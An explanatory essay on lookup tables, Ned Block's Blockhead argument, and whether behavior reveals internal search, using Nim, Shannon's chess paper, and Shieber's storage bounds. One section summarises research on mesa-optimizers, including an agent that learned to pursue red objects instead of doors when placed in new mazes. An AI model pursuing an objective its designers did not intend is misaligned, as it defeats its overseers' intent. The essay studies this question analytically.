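# Lookup Tables, Blockhead and Whether Behavior Shows Internal Search

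## Three ways to produce the same behavior

A lookup table stores a separate entry for every input a machine can receive, and the machine answers by reading the matching entry. Programmers use tables to save work, but in philosophy they raise a puzzle about how a system produces a good answer. The system might work the answer out when someone asks, or it might retrieve an answer that someone worked out beforehand, and an observer who sees only questions and answers may be unable to tell which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the best-known version of the puzzle. It describes an imaginary machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that converses from a list of every sensible conversation up to a fixed length.

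Block asked whether such a machine is intelligent. A narrower question is whether a system searches, meaning that it generates candidate actions or plans at run time, scores them against an objective, and chooses based on the scores. This question now matters in practice because engineers train neural networks that answer well by methods nobody wrote down.

"Behavior" here means a system's complete mapping from inputs to outputs, including what it would have done on inputs it never received. Block calls this "actual and potential behavior". Two players who made the same moves in ten games have the same behavior in this sense only if they would also make the same moves in every other possible game. The mapping leaves out how long the system takes, so two programs with the same behavior may still differ in speed.

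### Nim, played three ways

Nim is a game simple enough to show the whole problem. Two players start with several heaps of objects and take turns removing one or more objects from any one heap. Whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton named and solved the game in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901). Riis (2024) points out in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that the best moves depend only on the current position. So the input is a position, the output is a move, and a player's behavior is a list of the move they make in each position.

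Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 objects. There are twelve legal moves, and three quite different programs can find the right one.

The first program tries each move, then each reply, and so on until no objects remain. It then works backward, assuming each side picks its best move. An empty board is a loss for the player whose turn it is, since the opponent has just taken the last object. A single heap is a win, because the player can take all of it. Two heaps of 1 are a loss, since any move leaves the opponent a single heap. Heaps of 1 and 2 are a win, because taking one object from the larger heap leaves the opponent with 1 and 1. Programmers call this procedure minimax, because one side tries to maximize the score while the other tries to minimize it.

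The game can be played out from 3, 4, 5 in 431,128 ways, but these pass through only 120 distinct positions, so a program that stores its result for each position finishes quickly. It finds only one winning move, reducing the heap of 3 to 1. The opponent then faces 1, 4, 5 and has ten possible replies, each of which leaves the program another winning move.

The second program has a lookup table with one entry per position. The entry for 3, 4, 5 is equivalent to "first heap, leave 1". On its turn, the program finds the entry for the current position and makes that move. It doesn't look ahead, and nothing inside it represents winning or losing. Someone had to fill in the table, perhaps by running minimax once on each position and recording the result. Doing work before the input arrives and storing the results for later is called precomputation.

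The table also has to be stored. With five heaps of up to 15 objects, each heap has 16 possible sizes, including zero, so the table needs 16^5 = 1,048,576 entries. At one byte per move, that is about a megabyte. Eight heaps of up to 255 objects give 256^8 = 2^64 positions, roughly 1.8 × 10^19, and at two bytes per move the table would take up about 37 million terabytes. Sorting the heaps by size before each lookup would shrink the first table to 15,504 entries, but the program would then rely partly on a rule instead of on the table alone.

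The third program is that kind of thing throughout: a direct rule, a short procedure that computes the right move without an entry for each position and without comparing plans. Bouton found it. Write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and look at each column. An odd number of 1s in the column gives a 1 in the total, an even number gives a 0. (Programmers call this operation exclusive-or, or XOR.)

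```
3   =  0 1 1
4   =  1 0 0
5   =  1 0 1
XOR =  0 1 0   =  2
```

The winning move makes the total zero. The rule finds it by XORing each heap with the total, which turns 3 into 1, 4 into 6, and 5 into 7. Players can only remove objects, so the only legal choice is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. The result, 1-4-5, appears in Bouton's list of "safe combinations".

The proof that this always works is short. If the total is zero, any move changes at least one binary digit in exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, so the new total cannot be zero. If the total is not zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. The player can change that 1 to a 0 and set the digits to its right so that every column comes out even. This always makes the heap smaller, because a binary digit outweighs all the lower digits put together, so the move is legal and leaves zero. The empty board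 has total zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually takes the last object. The argument holds for any number and size of heaps, and the same few lines of code handle the game whose table would fill 37 million terabytes.

### One behavior, three mechanisms

In the game with five heaps of up to 15, one position in sixteen has a total of zero and is lost against good play. All three programs win from each of the other 983,040.

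The three programs need not make the same moves, because, as Bouton noticed, the winning player can often choose among the heaps. From 4, 5, 6, for instance, a player can win by cutting the 4 to 3, the 5 to 2 or the 6 to 1. A convention can remove these differences. When several moves win, the program makes the one in the leftmost heap, and when none does, it takes one object from the first nonempty heap. If all three programs follow this convention, they make the same move in every position, including positions that no one will ever set up. In machine learning terms, they then share one policy, a mapping from situations to actions regardless of how a system implements it, although only the minimax program searches.

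*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), describes all three methods within a couple of pages. Shannon gave the binary formula for Nim, then explained how a machine could in principle play perfect chess, either by following every variation to its end or by using a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every possible position. He judged both chess methods hopeless in practice, since there are about 10^120 variations and about 10^43 positions. No comparable formula is known for chess.

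Shannon's paper also shows that the distinction between rule and search is a little blurry. His design for a Nim machine lists every legal move, uses the formula to score the position after each one, and picks the move with the highest score, rather than going straight to the winning move. This meets the definition of search, although it looks only one move ahead and the score is exact. It seems better not to count the similar step in Bouton's rule that checks which heap would shrink, since it only tests whether one number is smaller than another, and the program never forms the losing moves or compares where they lead. Still, both programs use the same formula, and a classification that depends on how a program uses a formula will have some awkward cases.

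The word "search" can also mislead. Block writes that his machine "searches its list of sensible strings", and he calls a second version, which stores the conversations as a branching tree, a "tree-searcher". Here "search" means retrieval, or finding the stored entry that matches the input. A program could scan a million Nim entries one at a time, and take longer than minimax would, without ever comparing the outcomes of two moves. When several stored conversations fit what the interrogator has typed so far, Block's machine picks one at random rather than by a score. Minimax builds its tree during the turn and compares the branches, while Block's machine follows branches that were stored before the conversation began.

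The three Nim programs also agree only on positions that the table covers. If a sixteenth object is added to one heap, the five-heap table has no entry for the position, while the rule still works and so does minimax, though more slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* illustrates this gap with a world where nobody knows how addition works and pocket calculators store sums that experts typed in, for numbers from zero to one hundred. Such a calculator reports an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. A table that covered every possible input would never fail this way, which is why the thought experiments use complete tables and why real ones are easier to detect.

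### What a trained network does

It is not obvious which of these three programs a trained neural network is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and that the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. In the simplest case, the weights stay fixed after training and a computer applies them to each new input, so training is one more kind of precomputation.

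A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It has a fixed number of steps because the network has a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in transformers, the design behind most current language models, a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper. That limit does not by itself exclude search. Shannon's one-move-deep Nim machine could score all its moves in parallel and then take the best, and a fixed stack of layers might do something similar.

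Chain of thought loosens the limit. The model writes a piece of text, reads it back along with the question, and runs again, so a thousand pieces of intermediate text give it a thousand forward passes in sequence. To measure how much this contributes, He and colleagues had public-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, work through competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME. They then erased the finished chain and made the model answer without it. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

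But a model can take more steps without searching. In another of their experiments, small transformers had to combine a long list of symmetry operations into a single result, like tracking a deck of cards through a series of shuffles. The models that wrote down the running result after each operation got the right answer for lists of every length. They applied a direct rule at each step, without considering candidates or choosing among them.

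Other chains look much more like search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one, adapted from real output, in which a model is given a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The chain lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks each against the riddle, and settles on the coffee bean. If the chain reflects how the model reached its answer, the model generated candidates, scored them and chose one. It is less clear that the chain does reflect this, since earlier experiments that He and colleagues cite found that chains often fail to state the true reasons for an answer.

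A network that plays Nim well might hold memorized positions, some version of Bouton's XOR rule, a shallow look-ahead, or a mixture. The rule is short, but that isn't enough reason to assume the network uses it. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained Nim players in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The learning got worse as the boards grew. Neural networks have trouble learning to tell whether a long row of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and applying Bouton's rule requires computing this for every column.

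### When a system counts as an optimizer

AI safety researchers most often start from the definition of search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

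On this definition, being an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", and good results are not enough. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm that searches for ways to do so. Its designer did that searching. Minimax qualifies as an optimizer because it searches a space of moves using an explicit score for winning. The Nim table and Bouton's rule do not qualify, however well they play. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same distinction to learned systems. A model that learns the correct output for every input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer, and tic-tac-toe creates no pressure for training to produce one, because simple rules already play it perfectly. They also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to check whether a given network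 is one.

The distinction matters most in situations that training did not cover. A system that searches can find new ways to reach its objective there, and that objective may not be the one its designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When placed in a maze with blue doors, the agent competently heads for red objects instead. A system that repeats stored responses may also fail in a new situation, but it will not devise a new plan to pursue the wrong objective.

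## The case that behavior never settles the mechanism

If being an optimizer depends on internal structure, an observer who has only inputs and outputs must infer that structure from them. Block gave the best-known argument that no such inference is certain. His argument is about intelligence rather than search, and some of the replies depend on that difference, so this section first presents the argument in his terms.

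### The view Block attacks

The view Block attacks comes from the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Many readers took this to define intelligence as the ability to pass.

Block defends a rival doctrine that he calls psychologism: whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do and everything they would do, and still one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. ("Intelligent" here means having thought or reason, as opposed to being cleverer than someone else.)

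Block repairs the behavioral view before attacking it. If "intelligent" means "passes the test", nobody can ask whether the test gave the wrong answer. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass is better, since a machine might pass once by luck, but this definition still relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA used about 200 lines of code to imitate a psychiatrist by spotting key words and returning stock phrases, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judges and supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds. He doubts that anyone could do this, and calls the assumption "an enormous concession to behaviorism".

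Defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly still excludes some people who may be intelligent, such as a paralyzed person or someone who has decided to act stupid. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals, each stating that the system produces a certain output given a certain input. Block therefore adds internal conditions, such as working muscles or a wish to cooperate. Conditionals that specify both an input and an internal state describe a capacity. On the repaired view, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

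In this form the view survives the standard objections to behaviorism. Those objections work well for pain, because an actor can show pain without feeling any, and Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain and never show it. It is harder to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever anyone asked it. Block offers his machine as an example of something that could.

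### The machine

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. Block calls a string of sentences sensible if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. The interrogator's side can be gibberish. He imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, writing out every sensible string and recording them all on tape. A simple machine then uses the tape like this:

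1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour runs out.

The programmers can save a lot of work by storing a tree instead. For each sentence the interrogator might open with, they write one sensible reply. Below that reply they list everything the interrogator might type next, write one reply to each, and so on. If the interrogator has only three possible sentences, each with two sensible replies, and the conversation lasts two exchanges, the list needs 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 strings. The tree needs 3 replies for the first exchange and 9 for the second, 12 in all. The tree also removes the random choice, so the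 same remarks in the same order always get the same answers.

In both versions the reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the machine can complain when someone asks it the same question twice. A table keyed to single sentences could not do this.

The programmers can keep the replies consistent by imitating a particular person. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a 1995 chapter that restates the argument, Block suggests an Aunt Bubbles whose strange nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer questions. Asked to explain general relativity, the machine types "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the interrogator then types a row of x's and y's, the machine replies, as Aunt Bubbles, that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

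Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy described such a machine in 1956, before Block did. Shannon had already imagined a "dictionary" of chess moves, and the two extended the idea to conversation. They wrote that a machine could store "arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli" and look up the right one for any situation, including its past history. With a suitable dictionary, they argued, it would satisfy Turing's definition without fitting the usual idea of thinking. Jack Copeland quotes the passage in a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper and notes that several philosophers later rediscovered the objection and that Block usually gets the credit.

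The machine is intelligent according to the neo-Turing Test conception, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation. Block grants that people might one day build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, and says that such a machine's intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

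Block calls the machine unintelligent because of what happens inside it during the conversation, not because programmers wrote its answers. In a footnote to the 1981 paper, he makes the same judgment of an identical machine that came together by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort".

Block also allows that intelligent processing can differ from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our movies, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently. He thinks calling them unintelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. Psychologism only requires that at least one kind of processing be too poor to count as intelligent. Block admits that he can't say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness".

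### Has Block just redefined "intelligent"?

People normally judge intelligence by what someone can say and do, so a critic may object that Block has changed the meaning of the word. Block replies with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's answer back onto the first, and so on. Both boards show the same game, so Jones is certain to win one and lose the other, or draw both. Onlookers take him for a genius until they learn the method, which he found in a comic book. Block argues that they change their minds about Jones without changing what they mean by intelligence, so the ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead.

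The story shows that much, but Jones is a weaker case than the machine because he needs two live opponents. Against only one, he has no moves to copy, so his potential behavior is nothing like a grandmaster's and a simple test would expose him. Only the machine matches an intelligent speaker in every conversation possible within the hour, and people's intuitions about it differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Blockhead does process information, however inefficiently, and that some people may think this and its behavior are enough for some level of intelligence. Block's reply to the charge is good, but it won't persuade someone who sees the machine as an odd kind of mind.

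### The time limit

The programmers need to know in advance how long the test will last. A critic could demand a test of no fixed length, which would expose any particular machine once the conversation ran longer than its stored strings. Block answers that people have a limit too. Few could keep going for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred, so being able to converse forever can't be what makes humans intelligent.

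But people stop because they die or get bored, whereas the machine stops because it has run out of entries. Given unlimited memory and patience, a person could perhaps go on forever. Block agrees, and says in the 1995 chapter that this is "definitely not the case" for the Aunt Bubbles machine. But he argues that a behaviorist isn't entitled to use the difference, because describing it means separating a speaker's language ability from their memory and motivation, which requires claims about what is inside the speaker.

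That works against behaviorists, but someone who wants to know whether a system searches is free to talk about its insides. They can use Block's concession that a table and a general method behave differently once the inputs go beyond what the table covers. But a longer table can match any test of a given length. Block also sketches a version in which the programmers keep adding to the tape during the conversation. They never see the questions, so the machine still does all the responding, and it has no fixed point at which it must stop.

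### Size, and what logical possibility proves

The most natural objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that an hour-long test would take roughly 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case. In the 1995 chapter he compares it to the claim that bachelors are unmarried, which holds even in a universe with very different physics. Likewise, if intelligence just is the ability to pass the test, no universe should contain an unintelligent machine that passes.

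In 1981 Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible. Matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would allow unlimited storage in a space the size of a head. Or the programmers might restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English and mix a few trees with ELIZA-style tricks. By 1995 he had dropped this suggestion and described the machine as "only logically possible, not physically possible".

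The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding a clause about size to the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources needed. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new clause is a condition on internal processing. For example, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that counts storage against a system. A table with m entries of b bits each gets log₂(m)/(mb). With 1,024 entries of 8 bits that comes to about 0.001, and with a million or so entries it falls to about 0.000002, however good the answers are. Nobody could work out this score from the answers alone, because it depends on how much the system stores.

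The appeal to logical possibility refutes the claim that good conversation guarantees intelligence. It does much less to weaken the claim that good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence, since evidence doesn't have to hold up in every possible universe. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though someone could invent a machine that makes smoke. Copeland defends Turing in a similar way. He argues that the table shows only that something could pass the test without thinking in some possible world very different from ours, while Turing claimed only that passing and thinking go together in this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Turing's prediction was about probabilities, and that success over many long games with skilled interrogators should raise our confidence much more than success in a single short game.

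Block accepts something similar. In his 1995 chapter, he grants that "performance is evidence for competence". When an imagined critic asks how he knows that people aren't string-searchers, he appeals to common sense and to the experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology. Much of that research involves inferring a mechanism from what people do under controlled conditions.

Behavior in Nim can rule out a faulty mechanism without distinguishing between two that always find a winning move. Suppose an observer thinks a Nim player is equally likely to be running minimax, following Bouton's XOR rule, or reading from a table with a random half of its entries missing. The observer tests the player on twenty random winnable positions, and it finds a winning move in every one. If a missing entry always means a wrong move, the half-empty table had about a one in a million chance of passing, so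 the observer can practically rule it out. Minimax and the rule were both certain to pass, so they remain equally likely.

A complete table would also have passed. If the observer had given it a chance of one in a thousand beforehand, twenty right answers would not lower that chance, and neither would twenty thousand. Any reason to dismiss it has to come from something other than the answers, such as how large the table would have to be. So behavior can be strong evidence against an incomplete store of answers and still give no evidence about whether the player searches, because ruling out stored answers does not rule out direct rules.

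### Does the machine give itself away?

A different reply, Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), accepts that the machine is unintelligent but disputes the reason. Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. On this view, Block's example supports a form of behaviorism. Following Wittgenstein, Ben-Yami holds that the internal processes may be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned.

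If Ben-Yami is right, Block never described two systems that behave the same but differ in intelligence. Much then depends on what counts as linguistic behavior. Block considers only typed sentences, and he stipulates that all of the machine's sentences are sensible. A critic who thinks that using language takes more than this might find the machine lacking something that the transcript doesn't show, and that disagreement is more about language and the mind than about lookup tables.

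The objection has little force when the question is about search. The three Nim programs play identically if they share a convention for choosing among winning moves, and Nim moves have no further meaning that one program could understand and another could not. So the moves can't be what makes minimax a search and the table a lookup.

### From intelligence to search

Hardly anyone thinks that search consists in behaving a certain way, as some people think intelligence does. To say that a system searches is to describe what happens inside it. Two programs may both alphabetize any list of names, one by repeatedly merging short sorted lists and the other by repeatedly swapping neighbors. A programmer who says that only the first merges lists hasn't redefined anything. Block had to use a story about chess to answer the charge that he was redefining intelligence, but that charge mostly doesn't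 arise for search.

People could still disagree about what "search" means. Shannon's Nim machine showed that a rule can be hard to distinguish from a search, and someone could stretch the word to cover looking things up. But they would be disagreeing about which internal structures count as search, so both sides would already agree that the answer depends on the structure.

If a program searches, accepts a finite number of possible inputs, always finishes, and always gives the same output for the same input, someone could store its output for every input in advance, as with minimax and the Nim table. The resulting table would behave the same way without searching. Therefore even the complete mapping from inputs to outputs can't guarantee that a system with finitely many inputs is searching. This argument no longer depends on an intuition about toasters.

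Behavior can't rule out search either. Given any table, someone could write a program that lists every possible output, gives a score of one to the output in the table and zero to the rest, and picks the output with the highest score. The program would be pointless, but it would meet the definition of search while acting exactly like the table.

Another of Block's examples shows that whether a system is intelligent and whether it searches can be separate questions. He describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It needs no enormous store of conversations, and Block thinks it isn't intelligent, though he admits that he has only sketched the argument. If the person considers three chess moves and picks the best, the calculation presumably includes states that correspond to each move and to the comparison between them. There is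 a fair case that the computer is then searching, whether or not it is intelligent.

AI safety researchers know a version of the problem from Scott Garrabrant, who asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He meant, roughly, an architecture with a model of the world, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that acts like an agent but has none of these parts.

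Garrabrant knew about the lookup table but thought it didn't settle the question, because making such a table might itself require an agent. His longer conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be somewhere in the program's history, or in whatever process drew our attention to the program. This gives up the inference that Block's argument attacks, from a system's behavior to what it is doing internally now. Garrabrant also stressed that neither "agent-like behavior" nor "agent-like architecture" had a clear definition. Defining agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the conjecture true but uninformative.

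### Blockhead and language models

Block's argument now comes up mostly in disputes about language models. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that he considered the company's language model LaMDA a person, based on his conversations with it. Two days after the story appeared, Block replied on Twitter that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly through electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. The philosopher Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* uses the exchange to illustrate a range of opinion, from Lemoine at the behavioral end to Block at the biological end.

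The tweet goes well beyond the 1981 argument. It concerns sentience, and it gives weight to the material a system is made of. The 1981 paper ruled out only one very simple kind of processing as intelligent, and it allowed that Martians could be intelligent. Someone can accept that Blockhead is no smarter than a toaster and still think that a silicon machine with richer processing would be intelligent. Pelczar describes the mainstream position today as the view that a robot whose artificial brain exactly matched a human brain's inputs and outputs might still have no mind, because it had the wrong internal wiring.

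Pelczar uses a Blockhead to argue against that position. In his example, a computer running an enormous Excel workbook replaces a person's brain. At each moment the computer finds the incoming pattern of nerve signals in the first column of the open sheet, sends the body the signal listed in the second, and opens the sheet whose number appears in the third. Since earlier inputs determine which sheet is open, the body can still learn and change its habits. Pelczar argues that this creature has beliefs and desires, just as the original person did. He holds that beliefs and desires are whatever features of a brain are directly responsible for the behavior we normally explain by them, and that those are its input-output features.

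A critic can answer that beliefs lie deeper, in the processing that makes a brain respond as it does, or that such a wasteful method can't amount to thought. Pelczar replies to the complaint about waste that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a workable body temperature, and nobody concludes that they fail to regulate it. His reply seems right. It is less clear that beliefs have to be the last step before behavior rather than part of the processing that leads up to that step, and Pelczar admits that his premise about this is common sense that could turn out to be false.

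Block and Pelczar disagree about whether a system's inner workings matter for having a mind, but the question of search doesn't depend on settling this, because neither thinks that matching behavior would reveal those workings. Pelczar holds that a brain running some future version of ChatGPT could have the same input-output dispositions as a human brain and be very different inside.

Other writers use Blockhead to describe what language models might be. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a deflationary view that these models are close to real Blockheads, more flexible than a fixed table but still dependent on shallow statistical patterns. The paper rejects that view based on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also examines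 whether language models work by lookup, leaving aside whether a lookup table could understand anything. Block had only common sense and psychology experiments as evidence that people don't work that way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers studying a trained network can add direct evidence about what information it encodes and how it uses that information.

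## The case that size rules out the table

An observer can't identify a complete lookup table from its correct answers, however many there are, but can rule one out if it would be bigger than the system itself. The complete table for five-heap Nim takes up about a megabyte, and sorting the heaps first still leaves 15,504 entries. A player whose whole program fits in a kilobyte has about half a bit per entry, which is not enough to record a move. If it still wins from every winnable position, it must be doing something other than looking up stored moves.

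Most people who make this argument are thinking of conversation, where the numbers are far larger. They need an estimate of how many entries the table would have and a limit on how much the system could store.

### Counting conversations

Block's figure of 10^1500 strings comes from an objection he raises against his own argument. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. Block's imagined objector supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

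In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) counts more carefully, using the tree version of the machine. The judge may type up to 500 characters per turn. With 95 printable characters, there are 95^500 possible messages, or about 7.3 × 10^988, and nearly all of them are gibberish. So McDermott restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus up to 40 characters of invented words such as names and up to ten punctuation marks. By a crude estimate, this leaves 3.3 × 10^367 messages, and the tree needs a branch for each one at every turn.

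Over 50 exchanges, the total is (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350. McDermott's preprint gives 10^17,500, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 10^22,278, taken from the version published in 2014. These large discrepancies don't affect the argument, because the judge's first message alone has more possibilities than there are Planck-length cubes in the observable universe. McDermott puts the number of cubes at about 2 × 10^185. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 meters, is roughly the smallest meaningful distance in current physics.

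The machine also has to store when to type each character. A person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could identify a machine that answered both at the same speed. McDermott attaches a list of times to each reply, one for each character. A judge could also type the same sentence twice, once slowly and once quickly, then ask which was which. The tree would then need a separate branch for every typing rhythm, so McDermott assumes that each message arrives in one piece.

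### How long a table can keep talking

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. The first answer was less than a minute. Shieber (2014) worked out the limit in more detail in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*.

Speech carries information at some rate, β. Each character of ordinary English carries about one bit, because the text before it makes it fairly predictable. At five characters per word and 200 words per minute, β is 5 × 200 / 60, or about 16.7 bits per second, so t seconds of speech can go in about 2^(βt) different ways. A ball of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α is the number of bits in a ball with a radius of one light-second. Shieber allows one bit per Planck volume, which makes α about 4.8 × 10^131. The table needs at least one bit for each way the conversation can go,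 so 2^(βt) can't exceed αr³. The longest test it can pass, which Shieber calls the critical length, is therefore

```
t = log2(αr³) / β
```

For the observable universe, Shieber uses a radius of 6.9 billion light-years. The store then holds about 4.9 × 10^183 bits, the logarithm is about 610, and t is 36.6 seconds. Cosmologists usually give a larger radius, about 46 billion light-years, because space has expanded, but even a radius ten times Shieber's adds only 0.6 seconds. Doubling the store adds 0.06 seconds. (The calculation also puts 1.616 × 10^35 Planck lengths in a meter, when there are about 6.2 × 10^34. Correcting this takes roughly a quarter of a second off the results that rely on Planck volumes.)

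A store that size would be useless, since a signal would need billions of years to cross it. If the signal has to cross the store before the test ends, the radius in light-seconds can't be larger than the length of the test in seconds. Setting the two equal gives about 27 seconds, and the age of the universe drops out of the calculation. Shieber also tried smaller stores:

| Store | Longest test |
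|---|---|
| Observable universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 s |
| Largest store a signal can cross during the test | 27.1 s |
| Radius of one light-second | 26.2 s |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 s |
| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 s |
| One-mile radius, one terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 s |

The last row is the only one with a storage density that engineers might recognize, and its 5.6 seconds is enough for about 19 words. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber's own summary of the result, describes a test of "no more than a few seconds", which fits that row better than the others. The figures also understate a little how long a conversation the tree version of the machine can handle. Only the judge's remarks multiply its branches, so if the two sides talk for equal times, the whole conversation can last about twice as long, though even a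 minute would be too short for a serious test.

These limits also weaken Block's early suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might hold the table. Shieber cites work in quantum gravity on the holographic principle, which says that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. Applying that limit reduces the 27 seconds to about 18.

### What passing a test shows about storage

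These calculations are for a table that covers every likely conversation, but a judge sees only a few. A machine could pass by storing only those, if its makers knew them in advance. Shieber addresses this by treating the Turing test as an interactive proof, a method from theoretical computer science in which a verifier becomes convinced by questioning a prover, with a small and calculable chance of error.

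In the standard example, Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures and aren't one network drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one, scrambles the positions of its dots, shows Peter the result, and asks which one she picked. If the networks differ and Peter has enough computing power, he can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2^k. Victoria never sees an ordinary proof, but after thirty correct answers in a row she has little reason to doubt him.

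Shieber supposes that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible tests. A judge draws k tests at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of them. The chance of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then below e^(-k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

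Storing the answers to 100 tests takes little room, but the machine can't predict which 100 it will be given. To do well by memory in half of all possible conversations, it must store half of the complete table, and halving the table shortens the critical length by only 0.06 seconds. A machine that passes many random tests, each longer than the critical length for its size, is therefore almost certainly not relying on memory alone.

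Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and claims only that it gives no practical reason to distrust a pass, not that passing the test has been shown to guarantee intelligence. That seems right, provided the judge draws the tests at random and keeps them secret. But real judges don't sample evenly from all possible conversations. If they stick to a topic they know the machine handles well, the result is what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", and someone who later reads the transcript can't tell it from a fair test.

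The size limit must also cover everything the machine can consult. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's remarks to the other, the same trick Jones used against the grandmasters. The program stores almost nothing because the judges supply all the conversation.

### A room for adding numbers

Conversation is a messy example because it is hard to say what counts as a sensible reply. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) used addition instead. The paper responds to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. Levesque asks what such a book would have to contain if the messages were sums.

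Levesque imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and a book, Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each divided into ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues through the list, then copies out the number printed at the end, which is always the correct total. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding, but Book A would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries to answer a question that fits on one page.

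A shortened Book A would not work either. Levesque estimated that the most people could store in 2009 was about 10^20 numbers. A book with 10^20 of the 10^200 entries would contain the answer to a randomly chosen list with probability 10^-180.

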